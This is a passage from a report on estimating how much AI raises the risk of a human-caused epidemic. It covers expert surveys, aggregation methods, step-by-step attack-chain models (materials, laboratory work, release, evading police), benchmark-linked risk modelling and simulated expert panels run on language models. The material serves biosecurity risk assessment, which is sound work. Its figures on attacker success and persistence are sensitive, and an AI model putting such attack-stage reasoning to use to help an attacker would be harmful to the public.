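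An organiser could ask each question in both formats and return any answers that don't match to the forecaster. Somebody who answers 0.3% and "1 in 3,000" has made an error of a factor of nine and will usually see it at once. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a comment on an online forum, also suggests measuring how well each forecaster handles small probabilities and weighting their answers accordingly. Such test questions would serve as seed questions for arithmetic, and would be much easier to write than seed questions about bioterrorism.

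### The 2025 panel study

The Forecasting Research Institute describes its 2025 survey as the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. TIME reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The participants were 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. Among the experts, 27 claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and eight in laboratory biology alone. More than three quarters of the experts had a doctorate.

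The institute asked participants for a baseline estimate of the risk, an estimate for each of the thirteen capabilities, and estimates of how far two safeguards would reduce the risk. For the safeguard questions, participants assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The first safeguard combined a requirement that the most advanced models stay proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, with protection against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The second was mandatory DNA screening in the major economies.

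| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and DNA screening | 0.4% |

Several other capabilities raised the median by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' results resembled the experts'. Based on the median estimates, the safeguards would remove about 90% of the increase in risk from AI in the influenza scenario. The institute found that the combination of safeguards also brought the risk close to the baseline when AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts.

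The second and third rows of the table are hard to reconcile. A high score on a written test raised the median more than a scenario in which half of all non-experts could actually make influenza virus, which sounds much more dangerous. The participants may have taken the test score as a sign that AI could also help skilled attackers in other ways. The difference is only a quarter of a percentage point, so it may also be noise. A third possibility is that people answer "somewhat more than 1%" to any alarming scenario, without much regard to how alarming it is. In that case, the direction of the change in the median is more reliable than its size.

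The experts' knowledge of AI was also out of date. Most expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but a model had already met the VCT condition by April 2025. TIME reports that the institute plans to survey the same experts again to see whether they have raised their estimates as they said they would. This would be a useful test of their conditional forecasts. If the experts accept that the condition has been met and still answer 0.3%, those forecasts were poor predictors of their later beliefs.

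The chart in the institute's summary shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. These intervals indicate how much the median might have changed if the institute had recruited a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts disagree. With enough participants, the interval becomes narrow even if individual answers range from one in a million to one in ten. Parry and colleagues' survey shows the spread better, since even the middle half of its answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

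Righetti's reviewers disagreed widely too. For some quantities, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap another's. The group's median estimate of the annual probability of a lone-wolf epidemic was 0.1% before any further AI capability, with a 90% range of 0.01% to 1%. If AI could coach attackers in both laboratory work and planning, the median rose to 0.6%, with a range of 0.1% to 3.3%.

Righetti's project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel study share people, so his results are not independent confirmation of the panel's. Righetti is one of the panel study's thirteen authors, and the institute recommended his five superforecasters because they had answered well in that study. He says, however, that he was unaware of the panel's 0.3% when he made his own baseline estimate.

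### Combining the answers

Suppose that five panel members give 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is the middle answer, 0.3%. The mean is the sum, 11.405%, divided by five, or 2.3%. To find the geometric mean of odds, convert each probability *p* to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), multiply the five results together, take the fifth root and convert back to a probability:

(0.00005 × 0.00100 × 0.00301 × 0.0101 × 0.111)^(1/5) = 0.0028, or 0.28%.

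| Method | Result | Roughly one in | If the 10% was a typing error for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 330 | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.28% | 360 | 0.17% |
| Mean | 2.3% | 44 | 0.48% |

The mean is eight times the median or the geometric mean, and one person's answer accounts for 88% of it. In the break-even example near the start of the report, a safeguard was worth buying if the relevant risk exceeded 0.3%. Given these five answers, someone deciding by the mean should buy it and someone deciding by the geometric mean should not, while the median gives no basis for deciding.

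By the law of total probability, the mean is right if the members hold rival theories, exactly one theory is correct, and each is equally likely to be the correct one. The member who answered 10% then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so her answer alone adds two percentage points to the estimated risk. A government that ignored her because the others disagreed would be ignoring most of its expected losses. But this reasoning only applies if she has a real reason for 10%. If she misread the scale, her mistake affects the mean more than the other four answers combined.

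The geometric mean of odds makes sense if everyone is estimating the same underlying number and their errors multiply it up or down. Suppose the right answer is 0.3%, and one member answers 0.03%, ten times too low, while another answers 3%, ten times too high. The geometric mean of their answers is 0.3%, while the ordinary mean is 1.5%, because the high answer dominates. However, the geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers. If the least worried of the five members had answered 1 in 2,000,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, the combined estimate would have dropped from 0.28% to 0.11%. A single answer of zero makes the combined estimate zero, so organisers have to replace zeros with some minimum, and their choice of minimum affects the result.

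A median resists outliers, so it is a sensible choice when some answers are likely to be mistakes. But in a panel of five, the median can more than triple if the person in the middle rounds 0.3% up to 1%. One such error would hardly matter in a large panel, but rounding to 1% is common and could affect many answers at once.

Forecasting tournaments often also extremise the combined probability, which means moving it further from 50%, on the reasoning that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and someone with all of it would be more confident. For a rare event, this can badly distort the estimate. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, a moderate adjustment for ordinary political questions, would cut 0.28% to 0.015%. An organiser who wants to extremise should at least move the estimate away from a sensible base rate rather than from 50%, but the base rate for this kind of epidemic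 is disputed.

A median also conceals information. It would stay the same if everyone above it doubled their estimates, and it can fall between two camps and describe neither. Comparing two medians is riskier still. TIME's headline said that AI could make pandemics five times more likely, which is the ratio of 1.5% to 0.3%. Imagine a panel of three people:

| Member | Baseline | If AI reaches the capability | Increase |
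|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times |
| B | 0.3% | 0.3% | None |
| C | 1% | 2% | 2 times |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2 times |

The two medians match those of the 2025 study, but nobody on this panel thinks the risk would rise fivefold, and the median increase is only a doubling. Organisers can avoid this mismatch by calculating each person's increase before taking the median.

Combining ranges causes a similar problem. Righetti reports the median of his reviewers' 5th percentiles and the median of their 95th percentiles. If three people gave ranges of 0.001% to 0.01%, 0.01% to 1%, and 1% to 10%, this method would produce 0.01% to 1%, which is just the middle person's range. Averaging the three probability distributions would preserve their disagreement.

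### Incentives when no outcome will arrive

Tournament organisers can reward accuracy because the questions resolve, but a question about a rare catastrophe provides very little incentive to be accurate, even if it resolves on time. Under a quadratic penalty, a common proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3% but reports 1% expects to lose an extra (0.01 − 0.003)², or 0.000049, of the stake. On a $1,000 stake, that is about five cents.

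Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also reward accuracy. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of methods for anticipating biological invasions, reports that such markets have forecast outbreaks of human infectious disease better than other methods. Those outbreaks were common enough for traders to make money from being right. Suppose instead that a contract pays $100 if a rare epidemic happens within two years, and trades at $2. A trader who thinks the probability is 0.3% can bet against the epidemic by putting up $98 to receive $100 if it doesn't happen. That is a return of about 1% a year, less than a savings account often pays, so she may not bet, and the price would stay too high. A trader who bets that the epidemic will happen can collect only after a disaster that might also ruin the market.

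Organisers can pay participants for their time rather than for accuracy. Righetti paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400, whatever they answered. A flat fee rewards neither accuracy nor exaggeration. Some experts may have other reasons to exaggerate, since their funding depends on how seriously people take the threat, while an employee of an AI company may prefer a low estimate. Keeping individual answers anonymous weakens both motives.

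Another approach is to include questions that resolve soon. Parry and colleagues asked their panel, in the same survey, to predict the trial's results and to estimate the probability of an outbreak. Paying for accuracy on the trial questions would have encouraged people to read the material carefully, and some of that care might have carried over to the outbreak question. But it would not have rewarded better answers to the outbreak question.

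Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasts on questions that can't be resolved. The organisers set up two panels that can't communicate, and pay the members of each for predicting the other panel's median. If a member expects the other panel to contain careful people with much the same evidence, her best guess about their median is her best guess about the right answer. This gives her a reason to work hard, and the organisers can pay her within weeks.

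Critics object that paying experts to predict another panel's median rewards conformity. Suppose a virologist has seen unpublished results that convince her the risk is 3%, but she expects the other panel to say 0.3%. The answer that pays her most is 0.3%, so the organisers lose information that only she could have given them. Published estimates make this worse, because anyone paid to predict a panel's median today could copy the last one. A series of surveys might then agree with one another even if all of them were wrong.

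Organisers who use reciprocal scoring can identify members who think the majority is wrong by asking each member for their own belief and for a prediction of the other panel's, and paying only for the accuracy of the prediction. However, members still have no financial incentive to report their own belief accurately, and that belief is what the organisers want to know. Reciprocal scoring is probably most useful for encouraging effort when the panels share nearly all of their evidence, and least useful for finding out what a few specialists know.

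### Pairing scenarios with underwriters

All of these methods assume that the panel can imagine how the event might happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that imagining this is the main difficulty for advanced AI, because analysts tend to infer future disasters only from past ones. To separate imagination from estimation, it proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers summarise the results, and the cycle repeats with new scenarios.

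The idea has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In 2024, a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction. No such attack had ever happened, but the details let insurers work out which insured buildings and workers would be affected.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each cycle moves some events out of the last category. In the simplest version of their model, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from a random number of events. Analysts can therefore add the expected losses from separate scenarios if they don't count the same catastrophe twice.

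The proposal keeps the writers and underwriters independent, which should stop writers who become attached to a story from also deciding how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain panic as well as complacency, since an underwriter can give an implausible story a very low probability. The proposal rests on a mathematical model rather than a trial with real underwriters, who may be misled by vivid stories. Adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable, but people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one. Organisers could check for this by asking different underwriters to estimate the probability of the same scenario with some details removed. The shorter version should never receive a lower estimate.

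## Building the estimate from a chain of steps

Someone asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic has to weigh motives, laboratory skill, policing and the biology of viruses all at once. Decomposition means splitting the question into smaller ones, finding a number for each, and combining the answers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to the nuclear industry. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure from the chances of smaller ones. Its engineers used fault trees, which start from the disaster and work back to its causes, and event trees, which start from a mishap and branch forward to its possible outcomes.

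For biological attacks the usual formula is

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds.

Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody attempts an attack every two years on average, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that a success kills a million people. Then 0.5 × 0.02 gives 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century, and the expected harm is 10,000 deaths a year. About 99 years in 100 would have no deaths, and the other would have a million. For events this rare, the expected number of successes per year is almost the same as the probability of a success that year.

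AI could affect each term separately. It might tempt more people to try, help more of them succeed, or make a success deadlier.

### Steps in sequence and alternative routes

An attacker has to obtain materials, make the pathogen and release it. The chain rule of probability gives the chance of doing all three:

Pr(all three) = Pr(obtain) × Pr(make | obtain) × Pr(release | obtain and make).

If three steps have probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, multiplying them gives an overall probability of 2%. This calculation is exact if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps.

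AI can raise the overall probability most at the steps where the attacker would otherwise be most likely to fail. If AI made it certain that the attacker could obtain the materials, the overall probability would rise from 2% to only 4%, but if it made success in the laboratory work certain instead, the probability would rise to 20%.

Some steps offer more than one route. If two independent routes have success probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). For probabilities of 30% and 20%, this is 44%. Adding them would give 50%, which double-counts the 6% of cases in which both routes work. Overlooking a route makes the estimate too low, since an analyst who considered only the first would enter 30%. The formula applies only if the attacker can try both routes. If a failed first attempt alerts the police, the attacker gets only one choice, and the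 probability is somewhere between 20% and 30%.

### When steps succeed or fail together

People who are good at one difficult task tend to be good at the next. An analyst who ignores this can get the overall estimate badly wrong, even with the right average for every step.

If 10% of attackers are competent and have an 80% chance of success at each of three steps, while the other 90% have a 5% chance at each, the average success rate at every step is 12.5%. Multiplying the averages gives a 0.125³, or 0.2%, chance of completing all three. But the competent attackers complete all three steps 51% of the time and the others almost never do, so the true figure is about 0.1 × 51%, or 5.1%, which is 26 times higher.

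When attackers have alternative routes, calculating from averages overestimates their chance of success instead. If the same attackers needed only one of three routes to work, the averages would give a 33% chance of success, but the true chance is 23%. The incompetent attackers fail on every route for the same reason, so having three routes helps them less than it would if the routes failed independently.

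Analysts should estimate each step's probability of success among people who have completed the earlier steps, rather than use an average rate. In Righetti's example, a laboratory procedure has 14 hard steps. If a technician makes a mistake at each with the 3% frequency found in surgery, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.97¹⁴, or 65%. Righetti points out that this estimate is biased downwards, because a surgeon who has succeeded ten times is probably better than average and so more likely to succeed at the eleventh. Analysts can also use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which, and include a common cause of success at several steps, such as the attacker's skill.

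### A model of lone attackers

Of the estimates in this report that break biological risk from AI into steps, Righetti's is the most fully documented. It covers attackers working alone or in groups of up to five, and it multiplies six quantities: the number of people with enough education and money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would get past practical obstacles and the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He estimates the early steps separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

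Most of these inputs rest on several rough comparisons. One comparison for practical obstacles is a database of 581 terrorist attempts to acquire a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, 45% of which succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 attempts succeeded, or 21%. For willingness, he judged that past cases suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Attempts to assassinate the American president are roughly ten times as frequent, and he thinks the true rate of epidemic plots could be that high if many go unrecorded. His estimate for graduates, 0.03 per million a year, is about midway between these two rates on a logarithmic scale.

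The laboratory success rate contains a small model of its own, because persistence matters. Of attackers who put in at least a month, he assumes that 32% last three months, 16% last six and 8% last a year. The median respondent in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. So 16% of attackers give up between three and six months, 8% give up between six months and a year, and 8% carry on for longer:

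0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% = 0.97%.

That is very close to the 1% he uses. More than half of the successes come from the 8% who persist for a year. To raise the overall rate by much, AI would have to help people who would otherwise give up within six months.

These are the values in his summary table, with one row relabelled:

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
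| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would not be stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Capable people | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| Would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |

The attacks add up to 0.0087 a year, or about one every 115 years. Multiplying by the 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic gives a 0.17% chance of an epidemic each year, close to the 0.15% that Righetti reports.

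The third row is relabelled because the label in his summary is almost certainly a mistake. The summary describes the row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which would mean that 67% of the PhDs fail. It would also mean that the police stop experts twice as often as novices, although he argues that experts can more easily give a plausible reason for their orders. A more detailed table in the same work lists nearly the same figures, 65% for PhDs and 26% for the others, as success rates.

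Both readings give a final probability of 0.17%, so that figure can't distinguish between them. Compared with the corrected reading, the literal one halves the number of capable PhDs but doubles the number of capable people in the other two groups, and these changes happen to cancel in the final probability. The number of capable people is a better check. Righetti reports 89,000, while the literal reading gives 278,000 and the corrected one 152,000. With the inputs from his detailed tables, which also put laboratory success for "everyone else" at 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the total falls to 97,500 and the annual probability to 0.15%.

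Even the detailed tables leave some inconsistencies. Righetti writes that he raised the novices' success rate against practical obstacles from about 20% to 50%, reasoning that anyone who has already made a virus must be unusually able, but the table below lists 26%. Using 50% would raise the annual probability only to about 0.19%, because the PhDs account for most of the risk.

### What changes when AI helps

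In Righetti's main AI scenario, a trial finds that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus, and a panel of security experts rates the attack plans graduates write with AI's help as satisfactory. He puts the annual probability at about 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. The baseline is 0.15%, with a range of 0.02% to 1.4%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

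Making his changes one at a time, with the inputs from his detailed tables, shows where the increase comes from:

| Change, added to those above it | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
| Everyone else's rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Graduates and everyone else become twice as willing to try | 1.13% |

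Only the first change follows directly from the trial result, and it accounts for about a third of the increase. The rest depends on judgements that are reasonable but that the trial would not test. Righetti assumes that an AI good enough to teach graduates would also help experts, and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. Without the second assumption, the estimate would rise only to 0.68%. If AI gave no help in the laboratory, doubling willingness to try would add only about 0.04 percentage points, because hardly any of the extra people would succeed.

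He keeps the rate of getting past practical obstacles the same, although the scenario includes help with planning. He assumes that this help offsets the lower ability of the people who now get through the laboratory stage. This is the correlation problem again, because once AI makes the laboratory work easier, passing that stage is weaker evidence of a person's general competence.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because the newly capable people are less inclined to attack than the PhDs. With the detailed inputs, the PhDs' share of the risk falls from about three quarters in the baseline to about a fifth in the AI scenario. In a more severe scenario, AI also helps to identify dangerous new viruses. This raises the probability only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year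 because such an epidemic is assumed to be four times as deadly.

His 11 reviewers gave slightly lower probabilities, which rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000, with a 90% range of 550 to 250,000 in the AI scenario. Expected deaths rose by a smaller factor than the probability, but this may only be an effect of comparing medians.

### Why the simulation gives a different answer

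Righetti reports 2,000 deaths a year, while multiplying an annual probability of 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750. The figures differ because he used Monte Carlo simulation instead of multiplying single values. The simulation draws each uncertain input at random from its range and multiplies the draws, and he repeated this 100,000 times.

A simplified version shows why the answers differ. Suppose the annual probability is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, and the death toll is equally likely to be 100,000, 1 million or 10 million. The nine combinations give between 10 and 100,000 expected deaths a year. Their median is 1,000, but their mean is 13,690 because the worst combination contributes more than the other eight combined. When inputs range over factors of ten or a hundred, the median and mean can be far apart.

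Righetti's headline figures appear to be medians of the simulated results, but his figure of 2.5 million deaths is closer to a mean. If deaths follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with his 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million, the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million. Multiplying a median probability by a mean death toll gives neither the median nor the mean of the product.

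The mean matters more than the median for a decision, as it does when panel members hold rival theories. If his simulated results are roughly lognormal, the mean annual probability is about 0.35% before any further AI capability and 2.6% in the AI scenario. Mean deaths would be about 8,000 and 58,000 a year, four times the figures he calls expected deaths, and AI would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. The 0.3% threshold in the earlier invented break-even example is between his median and the 0.35% mean.

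### From benchmark scores to model inputs

Righetti imagined a trial result and adjusted the inputs by judgement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a procedure that anyone could repeat for each new AI model. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in managing risks from AI. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a few representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
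2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the steps an attempt must get through, and the damage.
3. Estimate every input for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, usually benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each input would change at different levels of capability.
6. Combine the inputs by Monte Carlo simulation.

The fifth step links test scores to risk. The organisers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each, they ask the experts to suppose that it is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten, and to estimate the chance that an attacker with that model would succeed at a particular step of the attack. They then draw a line through the answers so that they can convert any model's score into an input to the risk estimate.

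In an invented example, experts give an attacker a 10% chance of making a pathogen without AI, 15% with a model that can solve the first 20 of 50 tasks, and 25% with one that can solve the first 40. A new model solves the first 30, halfway between 20 and 40, so the estimate for this step becomes 20%. Using it in the earlier chain gives 50% × 20% × 40% = 4%, double the 2% without AI.

The procedure can be updated quickly, but its estimate depends heavily on the test. It assumes that a model that can do a hard task can also do every easier one. It also relies on experts to judge how much of the model's skill an attacker could use, and novices seem to use only part of it. Experts may not stand by their answers either, since a later panel's median was still 0.3% after a model had met the 2025 survey's VCT condition.

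Murray and colleagues account for some forms of dependence but not others. In each round of the simulation, they take all the inputs from one randomly chosen expert, so a pessimist's numbers are combined only with each other and the result reflects the full disagreement between experts. But they don't let the number of attackers rise with the chance of success, although they acknowledge that it probably would. Including that link raised the estimate from 0.68% to 1.13% in the last row of the table of changes above. They also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about average values, not variation between attacks, which probably makes the total too low when a few attacks cause most of the damage.

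So far the team has applied the method mainly to cyberattacks. In one check, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities that a security expert was to review, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of incidents to learn from. One scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so the team is also testing language models as simulated experts.

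### Applying the method to biology

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used this method to look for a shared minimum standard, a level of measured capability at which every AI company would have to strengthen its safeguards. They found one for cyberattacks, which applies to any model that at least sometimes completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done this, but two released in April 2026 did, one in two of its ten attempts and the other in six.

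For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. Their model divides an attack into six stages, from planning to escaping detection. Obtaining materials and releasing the pathogen can each be done by alternative routes, so a model that allows only one route for each would understate the risk. But nobody has observed how often any of these stages succeeds, because sophisticated modern attacks are rare. The stage-by-stage numbers for biology are therefore, in their words, "structured expert priors rather than empirical posteriors". In cyber security, analysts can use breach reports to correct a misjudged step.

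They also looked for a test that could replace the simulated network, but found none that covers the whole chain, distinguishes the best models from one another, and is widely accepted. The VCT covers only one stage. Anthropic's trials with experts cover more, but stop at laboratory work, and outsiders can't repeat them. The RAND Corporation ran an exercise in which teams wrote attack plans with and without AI, and found no significant difference. The exercise had a proper comparison group but scored each plan as a whole, so it gives no probabilities for separate steps.

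Anterola and colleagues describe what a standard would look like but do not set one. It would apply when, at the 90th percentile of a simulation based on expert estimates, AI multiplies the chance of a successful attack by more than a fixed factor, such as two. The increase would have to come from the stages that are hardest today, not from planning, where models already score near the top of the available tests.

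This rule is cautious because it uses the 90th percentile, so uncertainty alone can trigger it. Suppose an estimate of the whole chain had the same centre and spread as the novice laboratory trial's pooled result (1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62). Its 90th percentile would be about 2.1, which would trigger the safeguards even though the estimate would also be compatible with AI being a hindrance. Better evidence could then lift the requirement even if the model did not change, which gives companies a reason to pay for trials.

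Anterola and colleagues discount the easier stages, arguing that large gains in planning may not matter much while the physical stages remain difficult. This holds only if most attackers could already plan well enough without AI. The chance of completing the chain can never exceed the chance of its hardest step, but it is the product of the chances of all the steps, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. If AI raised success at planning from 40% to 80%, the whole risk would double even if the hardest step stayed at 1%. They also call the protection from the physical stages temporary, since laboratory automation and biological design software are making those stages easier.

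FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, heads a consortium that is working on the missing expert estimates for the EU's AI Act, and SaferAI leads the risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues, who include SaferAI staff and drew on a workshop of 22 experts, note that the Act's code of practice asks companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that specialists don't agree on what it is.

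### Many narrow questions or one broad one

Supporters of decomposition argue that people can answer a narrow question better than a broad one. A virologist can judge whether a novice would complete a procedure but has no special knowledge of how many people want to start an epidemic, and the reverse is true of a terrorism researcher. Murray and colleagues add that a detailed model shows which step matters most, where more research would reduce uncertainty, and which benchmark is relevant to which input.

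An estimate built from a chain of steps always omits some ways an attack could succeed, which an expert asked for the overall probability might have allowed for without listing them. Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer questions about individual steps, so the product of their answers may not correspond to any attack that could actually happen.

Errors also build up. Suppose that each of six inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the product could be wrong by a factor of about 15, which is three to the power of the square root of six. If the experts share a bias, the errors don't cancel, and six inputs that are each 20% too high make the product about three times the correct value.

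By that standard, breaking the estimate into steps still looks worthwhile, because individual answers to the broad question vary even more widely. The middle half of the first answers that Parry and colleagues collected covered a 200-fold range. But the advantage disappears if one input is as uncertain as the broad question, and willingness to attack may be that uncertain.

Murray and colleagues compromise by splitting a step until an expert can estimate it, and stopping when there are data on the whole step but not on its parts. The best practice for biological risk seems to be asking both the narrow questions and the broad one, as Righetti did with his reviewers. A large gap between the two answers means that an input is wrong, the model lacks a route, or the overall impression was careless.

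### Attackers who adapt

The US Department of Homeland Security assessed bioterrorism risk with an event tree in which experts gave probabilities to terrorists' decisions, such as which pathogen to use. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), the National Research Council objected that terrorists, unlike valves in a reactor, make choices and adapt their plans to the defences they observe. It wanted the department to derive the probabilities of terrorists' decisions from models of what an intelligent adversary is trying to achieve.

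Analysts can overestimate a safeguard's benefit if they assume that attackers won't switch routes in response. In an invented example, an attacker has two routes, with success rates of 30% and 20%. Analysts assume an 80% chance that he takes the first, so they estimate his overall chance of success as 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20%, or 28%. A new safeguard then cuts the first route's success rate to 5%. If the analysts keep the same 80%, their estimate falls to 8%, and the safeguard seems to remove more than two thirds of the risk. But an attacker who always takes the better route had a 30% chance before and has a 20% chance now, so for him the safeguard removed only a third. Analysts could make the same mistake if one company tightened its model's safeguards and attackers moved to a rival's model.

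In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities. In their view, a probability for an attacker's decision describes the analyst's uncertainty about it and doesn't imply that the attacker decides at random. Models of strategic behaviour have their own difficulties because they require assumptions about what attackers want and know. Ezell and colleagues saw the two approaches as complementary because a model of the attacker's aims can supply probabilities for the event tree.

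Both sides can be right, because they have different uses in mind. A fixed probability for the attacker's choices is acceptable when estimating this year's risk with this year's defences, but misleading when someone changes a defence in the model without reconsidering those choices. This may be less of a problem for lone attackers than for organised groups, since many lone attackers are incompetent and, according to some of the literature Righetti reviews, not very strategic. He doubles willingness to attack in the AI scenario, which is a simple way to let attackers respond to better odds. But their interests can also change for other reasons. He notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

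### Whether the threat models have evidence behind them

A more basic objection is that a chain of steps can look rigorous even when little evidence supports any of them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin and colleagues, 2024) examined the research behind two common threat models: that language models give attackers information and help them plan, and that AI design tools help them create new biological agents. It found that the studies were early, often speculative, and weak or opaque in their methods. It concluded that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk.

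That conclusion applied to the models of 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The critics' complaint about evidence is less outdated. Researchers have since then run a randomised trial of novices in a laboratory, but Anterola and colleagues still could not find measurements for the whole chain.

A defender of decomposition can reply that governments and companies have to decide about safeguards anyway, and that a model with weak inputs at least shows which inputs are weak. Righetti rates the evidence behind his own inputs as good for the number of people with the means and for the death toll, moderate for practical obstacles, and poor for laboratory success, willingness to attack and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

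Better trials can improve the estimate of laboratory success, but willingness to try contributes more of the uncertainty. His 90% range for the share of PhDs who would try in a given year runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. This factor of 100 is wider than the range for the final probability. Public records may be a poor guide to how many people would try. They show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving the poison ricin, while some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Security agencies may know of plots that never became public, so they are probably better placed than any laboratory to narrow this range.

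## Using language models to produce the estimates

A model built from steps can need more estimates than a human panel has time to give. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's models of nine kinds of cyberattack. The model of a ransomware attack on a small company alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. The team approached 43 specialists to find nine who would take part. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round panel typically takes three to four months and that each member may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Murray and colleagues add that few people know both AI and the field at risk. Some analysts therefore ask language models to play the experts.

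### A simulated panel

Scalable Delphi copies the Delphi method, with a language model in every role:

1. The analyst writes down the quantity to be estimated, the assumptions and the evidence.
2. The analyst describes several experts, or "personas". The five for cyber security included a malware specialist, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
3. The language model answers separately as each persona, giving an estimate and its reasons.
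4. A language model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
5. The model sees this summary and answers again as each persona.
6. The analyst combines the final answers, using the mean for most quantities and the median for skewed ones.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware panel with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 11 minutes, for about $11. At that price, an analyst can change one assumption and rerun the whole panel. They also simulated a panel on sea-level rise. When they gave it measurements made after the original human study, its median estimates fell by 11–28%. A biosecurity analyst could likewise give a simulated panel the results of each new laboratory trial.

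### Testing estimates of things nobody can observe

Nobody can look up the true chance that a given attack succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz set conditions that any reliable method should meet. Its estimates must be accurate for similar quantities with known values, and they must improve with relevant evidence. Agreement with human experts counts as further support.

For the known values, the researchers used the success rates of AI agents on three cyber security benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and had the simulated panel estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true values was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about five percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When they also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation on two of the three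 benchmarks fell from above 0.9 to below zero. The accuracy therefore depended on the models' prior information about the agents.

The panels' estimates of their own uncertainty were much worse. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

None of these tests involved biology. Lorenz and Fritz tested only cyber security and the melting of ice sheets. Their results also don't carry over to very small probabilities. An average error of five percentage points is tolerable when the true rate is 40%, but it is more than 15 times as large as a 0.3% estimate.

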